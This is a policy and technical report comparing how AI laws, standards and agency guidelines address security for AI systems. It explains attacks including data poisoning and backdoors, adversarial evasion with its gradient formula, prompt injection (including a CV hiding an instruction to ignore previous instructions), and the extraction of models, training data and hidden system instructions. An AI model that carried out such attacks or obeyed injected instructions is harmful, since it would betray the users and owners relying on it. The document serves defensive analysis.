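# Cybersecurity requirements for AI systems in AI laws, standards and guidelines

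## What securing an AI system means, and the kinds of text that require it

AI security means protecting an artificial intelligence system, its model and its data against deliberate attack or unauthorised access. Governments, standards bodies and international organisations have published many texts that recommend or require it, from single-sentence principles to statutes with penalties. The texts overlap considerably but differ in the attacks they name, what they protect and the proof they require.

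An AI system is software, so it needs conventional cybersecurity, such as access control, patching and logging. It also contains a model, which is a very large set of numbers called model weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the model's outputs fit the examples in the training data. Programmers do not write the rules for the resulting behaviour, as they do for an ordinary program, and nobody can reliably infer that behaviour from the weights. An AI-specific attack exploits how a model learns or responds, and an attacker can mount one even if the system's ordinary software has no flaws.

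### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally sort harms by the property an attacker violates. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that the system does what its owner intended, on data that nobody has tampered with. Availability means that users can get the service when they need it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, ties eleven types of attack to these properties. A leak of the model or its training data is a loss of confidentiality, a wrong classification or a bypassed safeguard is a loss of integrity, and wasted computation is a loss of availability.

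Generative models, which produce text or images, fit the scheme less neatly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds misuse as a further aim, in which the attacker gets around the owner's limits on the model's outputs. For example, someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has not stolen data or disrupted other users. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify this under integrity, but a drafter who sees it as a harmful-content problem might well leave it out of a security chapter.

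### The attacks

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, so that it later misbehaves. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter and updated it continuously from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours and Microsoft took it down. A backdoor is a less noticeable form of poisoning. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives those images a false label, so the model learns to associate the patch with the label. The model then works normally until someone gives it an image containing the patch. An attacker can poison data without a break-in. The datasets behind large models are often lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

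In model poisoning, the tampering happens one step earlier in the supply chain, before an organisation obtains the model. Many organisations download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). An attacker can publish a model that already contains a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that persist through both fine-tuning and additional safety training. The downloaded file may also contain ordinary malicious code that runs on the user's machine. Scanners can look for such code, but they have no comparable way to check the weights for backdoors.

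Evasion is the crafting of an input, an adversarial example, that makes a trained model err. Researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. If the attacker has a copy of the model, the procedure is short. Write L for the model's error on an input x whose correct label is y. The attacker computes how L changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises the error:

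x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

An attacker without a copy of the model can query it repeatedly (fewer than 1,000 queries are often enough) or craft the input on a substitute model and then use it against the target. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, cites a case in which an evasion attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system caused losses of more than $77 million.

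Prompt injection is an attack on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. It is possible because applications combine the developer's instructions to the model with whatever text comes in. In direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction that overrides the developer's. People call this a jailbreak when the aim is to defeat the model's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from a third party, through a document or web page that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In this case the victim is the recruiter, who is the model's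 user. Prompt injection can do more harm in agents, systems in which a model can call tools. An email assistant can forward private messages to the attacker, and an agent that runs code can run the attacker's code.

Confidentiality attacks use a model's outputs to recover something its owner meant to keep private.

- Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, so the attacker checks whether the error on that record falls below a threshold. If the training data consisted of loan defaults, a positive answer reveals that the person defaulted.
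- Model inversion reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. With a face recognition model, the attacker starts from any image and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's confidence that it shows a certain person, until a likeness emerges.
- Model extraction produces a working copy. The attacker sends a great many queries and trains a second model on the answers. The copy's weights differ from the original's, but it does much the same job.

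An attacker can sometimes obtain the hidden instructions that developers give a language model simply by asking the model for them. For certain models and datasets, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of these instructions.

The most direct way to obtain a model is to copy the file containing its weights. An intruder with a stolen password or an employee with legitimate access can do this. Anyone who has the weights can search the model for adversarial examples at leisure and retrain it to remove its refusals. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attackers' methods against AI systems arranged under 16 tactics, includes such theft under "Collection" (finding the files in model repositories and storage) and "Exfiltration" (getting them out). Research surveys tend to omit it. Kiribuchi and colleagues exclude thefts that exploit ordinary weaknesses, and Vassilev and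 colleagues leave traditional attacks to traditional taxonomies. A drafter who takes a list of threats from these surveys could therefore cover model extraction thoroughly but miss someone simply copying the file.

Attacks on availability or cost make the system slow, useless or expensive. An attacker can inject a sentence that instructs a model to carry out a long, looping task before it answers. The service may stay up while the computing bill grows. OWASP, a volunteer security community, lists this risk as "unbounded consumption" in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers the most serious risks to software built on language models. OWASP (2026) checked the latest edition against thousands of real incidents, and prompt injection still ranks first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The list also includes misinformation, which can occur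 without an attacker.

### Why patching and access control do not stop them

A programmer patches a mistake in code by rewriting the faulty line and sending out a new version. The sticker on the road sign exploits a weakness in what the model's weights encode, so there is no faulty line to rewrite. A developer can retrain the model against one sticker, but the attacker can still look for another.

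Access control separates people who may use a system from people who may not, and most AI-specific attackers are among those who may. Someone who extracts a model may be a paying customer, a candidate who hides text in a job application is responding to an advertisement, and someone who poisons a web dataset may only have edited their own page.

Specialised defences exist, but their record is poor. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team circumvented 13 published defences. Adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data, makes models harder to evade, but it reduces accuracy and requires more computing. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the result, puts a mathematical bound on membership inference,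 but it tends to reduce accuracy and offers no guarantee against model extraction. The widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of formal security proofs that cryptographers have for some of their methods, so developers adopt a defence because it seems to work and drop it when somebody breaks it.

David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which keep input separate from commands so that the database never executes the input. An LLM has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next fragment from all of it. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions makes prompt injection harder, but David C thinks it may never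 be fully mitigated. He advises developers to assume that it will sometimes succeed and to use ordinary software to restrict what the model can then do. For example, a model that is reading an email from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger.

That advice is again access control, applied to the model, so conventional cybersecurity is still useful here. It can limit who alters the training data, confirm that a downloaded dataset matches the published one, and cap the number of queries. But it cannot distinguish a harmful input from a harmless one when both arrive by a permitted route. If lawmakers required immunity to prompt injection, therefore, no developer of an LLM application could honestly claim to comply. Developers could meet a requirement for tests, narrow permissions and logs, and inspectors could check that they had.

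### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI for defence

Policy texts on "AI and cybersecurity" often mix the protection of AI systems with two other subjects: criminals' use of AI to attack ordinary computers, for instance by having a chatbot write phishing emails, and defenders' use of AI to detect intrusions. In December 2025 NIST covered all three in one draft profile, reasoning that every organisation will eventually have to deal with each of them. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its foreign partners, covers only the security of AI systems, because they judged that other work already dealt with the use of AI for attack and defence.

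Either choice can suit an organisation planning its defences, but mixing the topics makes texts harder to compare. Ten pages on AI-written phishing, for example, lengthen a chapter on AI security without covering how to protect AI systems. The categories sometimes overlap. A malware detector that relies on machine learning is AI used for defence, and researchers who found an input pattern that got malware past one such product had attacked an AI system. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write malware is an attack on one system in preparation for an attack on another.

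Accidents fall outside all three. A model that misreads a muddy road sign has a reliability problem, which becomes a security problem if someone muddied the sign on purpose. "Robustness" can refer to either case, so the word needs careful reading in a statute.

### What each kind of text can compel

A principle states a general aim, such as keeping AI systems secure throughout their lives. Governments may later base laws on it, but no inspector enforces the principle itself. Guidance is advice, typically from a public agency, and it can be long and technical and still have no legal force. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their document creates no legal requirement and no legal defence.

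A technical standard consists of clauses precise enough for an auditor to check. Companies follow it by choice unless a contract, a public tender or a law requires it. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law the standard supports. A code of practice sets out how a particular group, such as AI developers, should behave. Most codes are voluntary, though legislators can let companies use one as evidence that they have met a legal duty. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can enforce it with the powers it grants them, such as fines or a ban on sales.

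Texts with more legal force tend to give less detail. Laws often require "appropriate" protection and leave the specifics to standards, which companies may be free to ignore.

Standards bodies such as ISO and ETSI use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a standard includes the sentence "the developer shall test the model for prompt injection before release", a developer who skips the test cannot claim to conform to the standard. If the sentence used "should" instead, the developer still could. A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to follow the standard, while a "shall" in a statute binds everyone the statute covers, whether or not they agree to it.

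### Four questions for any text

- Whom does it address? The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service, from the deployer, who uses it. A duty to check training data means little to a deployer who has never seen the data.
- What does it protect? The object may be the whole system, the training data, the weights, or only the most capable models.
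- Which attacks does it name?
- What must the addressee show, and to whom? The answer may be nothing at all, a file kept in a drawer, a report to a regulator or a certificate from an outside auditor.

The third question needs care because a text can name a threat without requiring a measure against it. A glossary entry on data poisoning only names the threat. A clause that obliges the provider to verify where training data came from, and to keep a record of the checks, requires a measure. A general duty to protect the system against manipulation is harder to classify, since it arguably covers every attack in this section but doesn't tell an engineer what to do about any of them. Coverage therefore needs two counts, one of the attacks a text names and one of the attacks it requires a specific measure against. A text that lists nine attacks and requires something specific against two of them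 scores nine for the first and two for the second.

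## International principles and the joint guidelines of cyber security agencies

By late 2023, governments had been endorsing AI principles that mention security for more than four years, but these principles gave engineers little guidance on how to achieve it. On 30 October 2023, the governments of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI. The code devotes one of its eleven actions to security and doesn't mention data poisoning or prompt injection. Four weeks later, the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries and eleven others published guidelines for building AI systems securely, which name both attacks and set out measures for each stage of a system's life.

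### What the principles contain

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, issued the earliest set of principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under principle 1.4, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", including under misuse and "other adverse conditions". These conditions presumably include attacks, although the principle does not name any. It also calls for a way to override, repair or decommission a system that behaves badly, which would be useful after a successful attack.

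A 2024 revision made the OECD recommendation vaguer about security. The original text listed "digital security" among the risks to manage, according to the blog summary *OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2019). The OECD has since moved the list to its principle on accountability, where it now includes "human rights including safety, security, and privacy". "Security" there could mean the physical security of persons. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, and governments have implemented principle 1.4 through what Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024) call a patchwork of regulatory requirements.

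All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It separates accidents from attacks more clearly than the OECD text does, calling unwanted harms "safety risks" and vulnerabilities to attack "security risks". It says that those who build and run AI should prevent and eliminate both. Taken literally, this is impossible, since nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection or adversarial examples. The same paragraph proposes only better frameworks for access to data, so that developers can train and validate their models on good data. Good data may make a model more reliable, but it does not stop anyone from copying the weights. Elsewhere the Recommendation calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", a phrase that omits security.

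The G7's voluntary Hiroshima Process code of conduct is more concrete because it focuses on what an attacker might steal. Under action 6, developers should keep model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities, and run an insider threat detection programme that matches the protection of their most valuable trade secrets. Research surveys tend to omit the outright theft of weights, whereas the code omits deliberate tampering with training data. It encourages developers to manage data quality, but only to reduce harmful bias. It does not address confidentiality attacks directly, but suggests privacy-preserving training or tests so that systems do not reveal confidential data.

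The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty in this group and requires the least on security. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May 2026. Article 12 obliges each party to take measures, "as appropriate", that promote the reliability of AI systems. These "could include" requirements for adequate quality and security, so a state could arguably comply without imposing any security requirement. The duty also falls on states, so developers would not have to do anything until a state acted on it. The Council of Europe's explanatory report mentions attacks in its commentary on discrimination, but that passage is about deliberate manipulation to make a system biased and would not cover an attacker who poisoned data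 to cause car crashes.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on advanced AI that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

The official copies differ because the text stayed open for new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the original six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, but not Sakana AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include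 verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

Most of the call concerns what models might do, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, or escaping human control. Developers commit to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to have a means of shutting their models down. On attacks against the models themselves, they acknowledge the risk from "the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration" and the importance of addressing it, but do not commit to any particular measure. Abliteration is an edit to a model's weights that removes its tendency to refuse requests, and anyone with the weights can attempt it. The call does not mention poisoning, prompt injection or the theft of weights.

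There are no shared risk limits either, and Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the call lacks means of enforcement. The promise to share information about serious cyber incidents may be the most useful one for AI security in practice, because a company that learns how someone attacked a competitor's model can check its own.

### The joint guidelines, stage by stage

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Agencies from 16 other countries co-signed the guidelines, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to them. The guidelines cover all types of machine learning and address four stages of a system's life cycle.

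Secure design begins with deciding whether the task needs AI at all. The team then works out what would happen to users, the organisation and wider society if an attacker compromised the AI component. The organisation can train its own model, fine-tune someone else's, or use one through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). This choice is partly a security decision, and an organisation that relies on an outside provider should examine that provider's security. Developers treat imported models as untrusted code, so they scan them and open them in isolation. They also check data before a model learns from it, including feedback from users, because Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong by learning from unchecked user messages. If a model can trigger actions, such as changing files, developers restrict which actions it can take. Outputs should not reveal needless detail, such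 as exact confidence scores, which make model inversion easier and which many users don't need.

The guidelines for secure development are largely about keeping records. Developers should hold suppliers to the standards they apply to other software and, for critical systems, have an alternative ready in case a supplier falls short. They should track their models, data, prompts and logs, protect the logs, and be able to restore all of these to a known good state after a compromise. Documentation should cover where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. It should also include cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Developers should also monitor their technical debt, the shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect this debt to be high in AI because development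 cycles are so fast.

For secure deployment, the agencies recommend standard cyber security against theft of the weights, and controls on the query interface against model extraction. These controls should detect and prevent attempts to obtain confidential information. The agencies also recommend that developers compute and share hashes of the model files as soon as training ends, so that recipients can tell whether anyone has swapped or altered them, although a hash cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there. Organisations should prepare for incidents with offline backups and trained responders, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. They should release a system only after security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

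In the last stage, secure operation and maintenance, the operator monitors the system's outputs for sudden or gradual changes and logs its inputs as far as privacy law allows. Monitoring may include detecting adversarial inputs. Updates install automatically by default. Because a change to the data, the model or a prompt can alter the system's behaviour, developers test major updates as if they were new versions. Developers also allow outside researchers to look for and report vulnerabilities.

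The guidelines name a good range of attacks, including data poisoning, model tampering, adversarial inputs, prompt injection, the reconstruction of models and training data, and the theft of weights. They give specific measures for fewer of them. Provenance records and hashes help defend against tampering, and query controls help defend against extraction. Prompt injection appears only as an example in the introduction, with no measure tied to it, although the advice on restricting actions covers much of what David C recommended against it two years later. The guidelines also have no dedicated measure against attacks that run up the owner's computing bill.

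### Why providers carry the burden

The guidelines also assign responsibility for security outcomes further down the supply chain to the provider of an AI component, because its users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to understand or address its risks. The provider should build in controls where it can and make the most secure setting the default. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

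The reasoning is sound for a simple chain. The recruiter whose CV-scoring tool follows hidden text cannot know whether or how the tool separates instructions from applications. The tool's maker can find out and limit the damage. But the maker has probably built on another company's model and knows little more about that model's training data than the recruiter does. It is both a provider to the recruiter and a user of the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recognise that such chains are becoming the norm and define "user" to include a provider that incorporates someone else's component.

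The guidelines' main audience is organisations that use hosted models or external APIs, many of which sit in the middle of the supply chain. The advice to them amounts to investigating the supplier, limiting the data they send to it, and falling back on their ordinary risk management if the supplier does not meet their standards. A small firm that buys access from one of a few large model developers has little power to insist on more. The rule sets out where responsibility ought to lie but gives the firm no way to enforce it.

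### The objection that it is only guidance

The guidelines are voluntary. The agencies disclaim liability for loss from their use and do not ask developers to report or prove anything. The wording also makes compliance hard to check. The measures describe a well-run organisation in the present tense, for example "you apply appropriate access controls to your APIs, models and data", without the "shall" or "should" of a technical standard. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about what is "appropriate" without either being wrong. Companies that neglect security may also be the least likely to read voluntary advice about it.

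At that point, agencies from 18 countries could probably have published only guidance together. Chile, Israel and Nigeria could all join because none of them had to change a law. Buyers can also write a shared text into contracts, and standards bodies can use it as a first draft. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which has provisions an auditor can check, grew out of the joint guidelines. These seem to me good reasons to have written the guidelines, though they are not evidence that developers changed what they do.

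### Later joint guidance

Some of the same agencies later covered parts of the life cycle in more detail. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. It recommends that these organisations obtain a threat model from the developer and keep the weights in isolated storage, such as a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device). This gives the buyer substantial work, whereas the 2023 guidelines make the provider responsible for most of the work. The two documents are compatible if the buyer holds the weights, because the provider cannot protect weights stored on someone else's server.

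*AI Data Security*, from May 2025, covers three risks: an unreliable data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Drift is the gradual divergence of real-world data from the data a model learned from, and it can happen without an attacker. The document is more specific about poisoning than its predecessors. It recommends that whoever compiles a dataset record a hash of each item, so that people who download the items later can discard any that have changed. This is meant to counter an attacker who buys an expired web domain and replaces its content, and it works only if the content was clean when the compiler recorded the hash.

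In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners published guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines. Because a wrong AI output in these systems can injure someone, the agencies advise first considering whether the plant needs AI, and keeping human operators responsible for decisions. The agencies have since issued separate guidance on AI agents.

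### France's risk analysis and Ireland's public-sector guidelines

ANSSI explicitly built its February 2025 risk analysis on the 2023 guidelines. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed the analysis, including India, Greece and Ireland, which had not taken part in the earlier guidelines. No agency from the United States, Australia, Japan or New Zealand signed.

The French document is addressed to users and operators as well as developers, and it begins with how an organisation uses AI. The more sensitive the use, the more mature and auditable the system should be. The document divides attacks into poisoning, extraction and evasion. It covers indirect prompt injection in a separate scenario, in which an attacker uses the AI system's connections to reach other systems. It therefore advises organisations to map the connections, remove any that the task does not require, and limit the use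 of AI to automate critical actions. The checklist also recommends filters that detect malicious instructions, though David C's argument implies that some will get through.

ANSSI is fairly unconcerned about training-data poisoning, which it thinks requires significant effort because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. This is hard to reconcile with the cheap web-based methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe, though placing bad data in a dataset is easier than making the finished model behave in a particular way. The broad checklist includes suppliers' financial health, fair and ethical data collection, and a way of working without AI if the system fails. Some of these items concern data protection or business continuity. The 2023 rule that providers should carry the burden has largely disappeared, so organisations that use AI have to ask themselves the checklist's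 questions.

In 2026, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) published *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, a set of guidelines only for public bodies. The guidelines draw mainly on ETSI EN 304 223. They are advisory, and following them does not show that a body has met its legal duties. They set out seven principles across five phases, and the fifth phase, end of life, gets far more attention than it did in 2023. Under the guidelines, a department that retires a system should dispose of the weights, prompts and stored data, revoke the system's credentials, and get confirmation from outside suppliers that they have removed their copies.

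Each principle comes with questions for managers, such as whether the test plan includes prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to extract training data, where relevant, and whether the department put its security requirements into the procurement specification before it chose a vendor. A public body has more leverage at that point than after it has signed a contract, so setting requirements early partly solves the small buyer's problem.

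Two worked examples show how much the measures should vary. In the first, a department of about 500 staff gives them an AI assistant in a web browser, with no access to their mailboxes or shared files. Staff complete training before they get access, and a small group tries the assistant for four weeks. Someone checks every month that the setting that keeps the department's data out of model training is still on. Staff may upload only documents they have inspected in full, because outside documents may contain hidden instructions. Few people will probably check the metadata and tracked changes of every file, so the assistant's lack of access to anything else is probably the better protection.

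In the second example, a large department builds a chatbot that answers several hundred thousand public enquiries a year, plus an internal version for caseworkers. The public version draws only on information already cleared for release, and the two run in separate security zones, so someone who manipulates the public chatbot should find nothing secret to extract. NCSC-IE also has the department encrypt the model weights as a sensitive asset, although the model is open-source and anyone can download the original. Encryption would make sense if the department had fine-tuned the model on its own material. Otherwise the greater danger is tampering with the department's copy, which a hash would detect.

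## The British code and the European standard ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known as EN 304 223, has 72 numbered provisions that separate what a developer must do from what would help but is not required. The joint guidelines of 2023 describe good practice without making this distinction. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three European standards bodies that the EU officially recognises. It took nearly all of the standard's wording from a voluntary British code.

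### How a national code became a European Standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, with a plan to submit it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. In a consultation on a draft from May to August 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. People who respond to a consultation on AI security probably care about it more than most, so these figures are weak evidence of what other firms would accept.

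The code uses "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do. The government describes it as an addendum to a separate British code for software, which contains much of the conventional cybersecurity guidance.

On 23 April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced the next version of the code, technical specification TS 104 223. A technical specification needs approval only from the ETSI committee that wrote it, but a European Standard also has to go through the national standards bodies. Those of more than 30 countries took part in the procedure for EN 304 223, according to ETSI's magazine article *A world first* (2026). The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted the standard.

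The text changed little when the specification became a European Standard, and the provisions remain almost word for word those of the British code. One useful change concerns other organisations' documents. The specification listed 21 of them as "necessary for the application of the present document", including frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. In the European Standard, ETSI moved all of them to a list of optional reading.

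### What the status obliges anyone to do

Because EN 304 223 is a European Standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian version took effect on 31 December 2025, and the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), published its version on 31 March 2026. Adoption as a national standard does not require companies in Estonia or Serbia to follow it.

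EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which concerns quality management, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026. A different draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is meant to cover the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

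ETSI nevertheless promotes EN 304 223 as a way to help implement those requirements, particularly for high-risk systems. That may be fair as practical advice, since a provider that already has an asset inventory, an incident plan and records of its training data will have less work later. But the provider will still have to show compliance with the Act by other means.

Britain's voluntary code, the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), remains in place. The government promised to update it to mirror ETSI's text, but the code's web page still listed no change in May 2026. The two texts are so similar that the delay makes little practical difference.

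### Five roles

ETSI divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups.

- Developers create or adapt a model or system. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is a developer.
- System operators embed or deploy a system in their own infrastructure or maintain it there. Contractors who do this for a client also count.
- Data custodians control the permissions for the data and its integrity. One system may have several, because some data may come from the operator and some from public databases.
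- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. ETSI presumably means indirectly affected. The odd wording was already in the British code, and it survived the whole approval procedure.

An organisation can have more than one role. A bank that trains its own fraud detector is both developer and system operator, and probably a data custodian too. ETSI says that, under the AI Act, a developer can be a provider, and a system operator is often a deployer but can become a provider by changing the system.

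Nearly all the duties fall on the first three groups. End-users have one duty, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. This makes sense for an employee but not for a consumer, who will never claim to conform to a standard.

The omission of resellers is more serious. Organisations that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the scope of the British code, and the ETSI standard defines no role for them either. These organisations might include websites where people upload and download models. A poisoned model could spread through such a site, and the standard leaves it to whoever downloads the model to check it.

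The joint guidelines placed most of the burden on the provider of an AI component, while EN 304 223 spreads it more evenly. Developers must tell system operators about any security threat they cannot resolve, and operators must pass the warning on to end-users. Operators must also run their own tests before deployment, with the developer's support.

### Thirteen principles in five phases

The 13 principles follow a system's life from design to disposal. Of the 72 provisions, 45 contain only "shall", 23 contain only "should", and four contain both. The table counts those four as requirements.

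| Phase | Principles | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Staff awareness; 2. Security as a design aim; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 3 | 5 |
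| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

The first two phases contain 57 of the 72 provisions, but the division between phases is loose. For example, the development phase includes limits on API access and plans for incidents, although these matter most once a system is running.

In the design phase, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. If the system will connect to others, it may have only the permissions it needs to function. This principle of least privilege limits what an attacker gains by taking control of the model. Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions. For example, a company that needs a model only to read text, but chooses one that also accepts images, gives attackers a second type of input to exploit.

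The development phase has the provisions that an auditor could most easily check.

- Developers, operators and data custodians keep an inventory of their assets and of the connections between them. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, a company with an inventory can look up which of its products contain that model.
- Developers who offer an API to outsiders apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of queries.
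- Developers build and tune models in separate environments, and training data that isn't public stays there.
- Developers and operators publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so that an outsider who finds a flaw knows how to report it.
- Developers release cryptographic hashes for any model components they share.
- Developers and operators run evaluations again on released models that they intend to use, instead of relying on the publisher's results.
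- Developers record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it.

An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the choice in writing, carry out a risk assessment and share the justification with end-users. Few firms would want to tell customers that they chose an undocumented model for lack of an alternative, so the disclosure requirement could influence purchasing decisions more than a general duty of care would.

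Several of these measures are only partly effective. A fresh evaluation will show whether a downloaded model performs as advertised, but will probably miss a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Query limits slow down model extraction but don't prevent it, and an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

After deployment, operators must tell end-users how the system will use and store their data, and must log system and user actions. Developers must supply patches "where possible" and have a contingency plan for when they can't, which is sensible because weaknesses in a model's weights can't always be patched. At the end of a system's life, developers and operators must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The provision on transfers is less well drafted, since it would, if read literally, require a company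 that shares ownership of a model with a partner to dispose of the model.

### What is left optional

The recommendations are concentrated in three areas. They make up four of the five provisions on human responsibility, four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring.

Developers must test a system before release as part of a security assessment. They do not have to use independent testers, share the findings with the operator, check whether someone could reconstruct the training data from the outputs, or test again after a major update. Operators must keep logs, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse them. Unread logs still help investigators after an incident, but an operator who doesn't read them is unlikely to notice a slow extraction attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour.

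ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from, but only recommends, with a "should", that the record include at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time of collection. ETSI reasons that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so they need records that let them trace it. Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain in March and replaces its pages with poisoned text, the method that Vassilev and colleagues describe. A developer who learns of this in June needs to know whether it copied those pages before or after the attacker replaced them. A record that said only "public web crawl" would arguably meet the requirement, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had copied the poisoned text.

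One argument for keeping the compulsory requirements modest is that ETSI intends the standard as a baseline, and its potential users include charities, local authorities and independent developers. A rule that everyone must hire independent testers would exclude many of them. The argument is much weaker against requiring developers to record the address and date of a web page, because the software that collects the page can do this automatically.

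### Which attacks the provisions cover

The table compares the attacks the standard names with the requirements that would help against them. It leaves out recommendations in the last column.

| Attack | Where the standard names it | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Introduction, definitions and several provisions | Records of public training data; checks on data; API controls |
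| Model poisoning | Nowhere by that name | Hashes; risk assessment of outside components; fresh evaluation |
| Evasion | Under "adversarial attack" | General duty to withstand such attacks; checks on inputs |
| Prompt injection | Introduction only, in its indirect form | Least privilege; warnings about unresolved threats |
| Model inversion and membership inference | A recommendation on threat modelling; inversion also has a definition | API controls, in general terms |
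| Model extraction | As "reverse engineer", in an example and in a recommendation on checking outputs | API controls |
| Theft of weights | Nowhere by that name | "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights |
| Running up computing costs | Nowhere | Query limits, incidentally |

Data poisoning has the best coverage because it is the only attack that ETSI both names and addresses with its own requirement. That requirement helps developers trace poisoned data but does not prevent poisoning.

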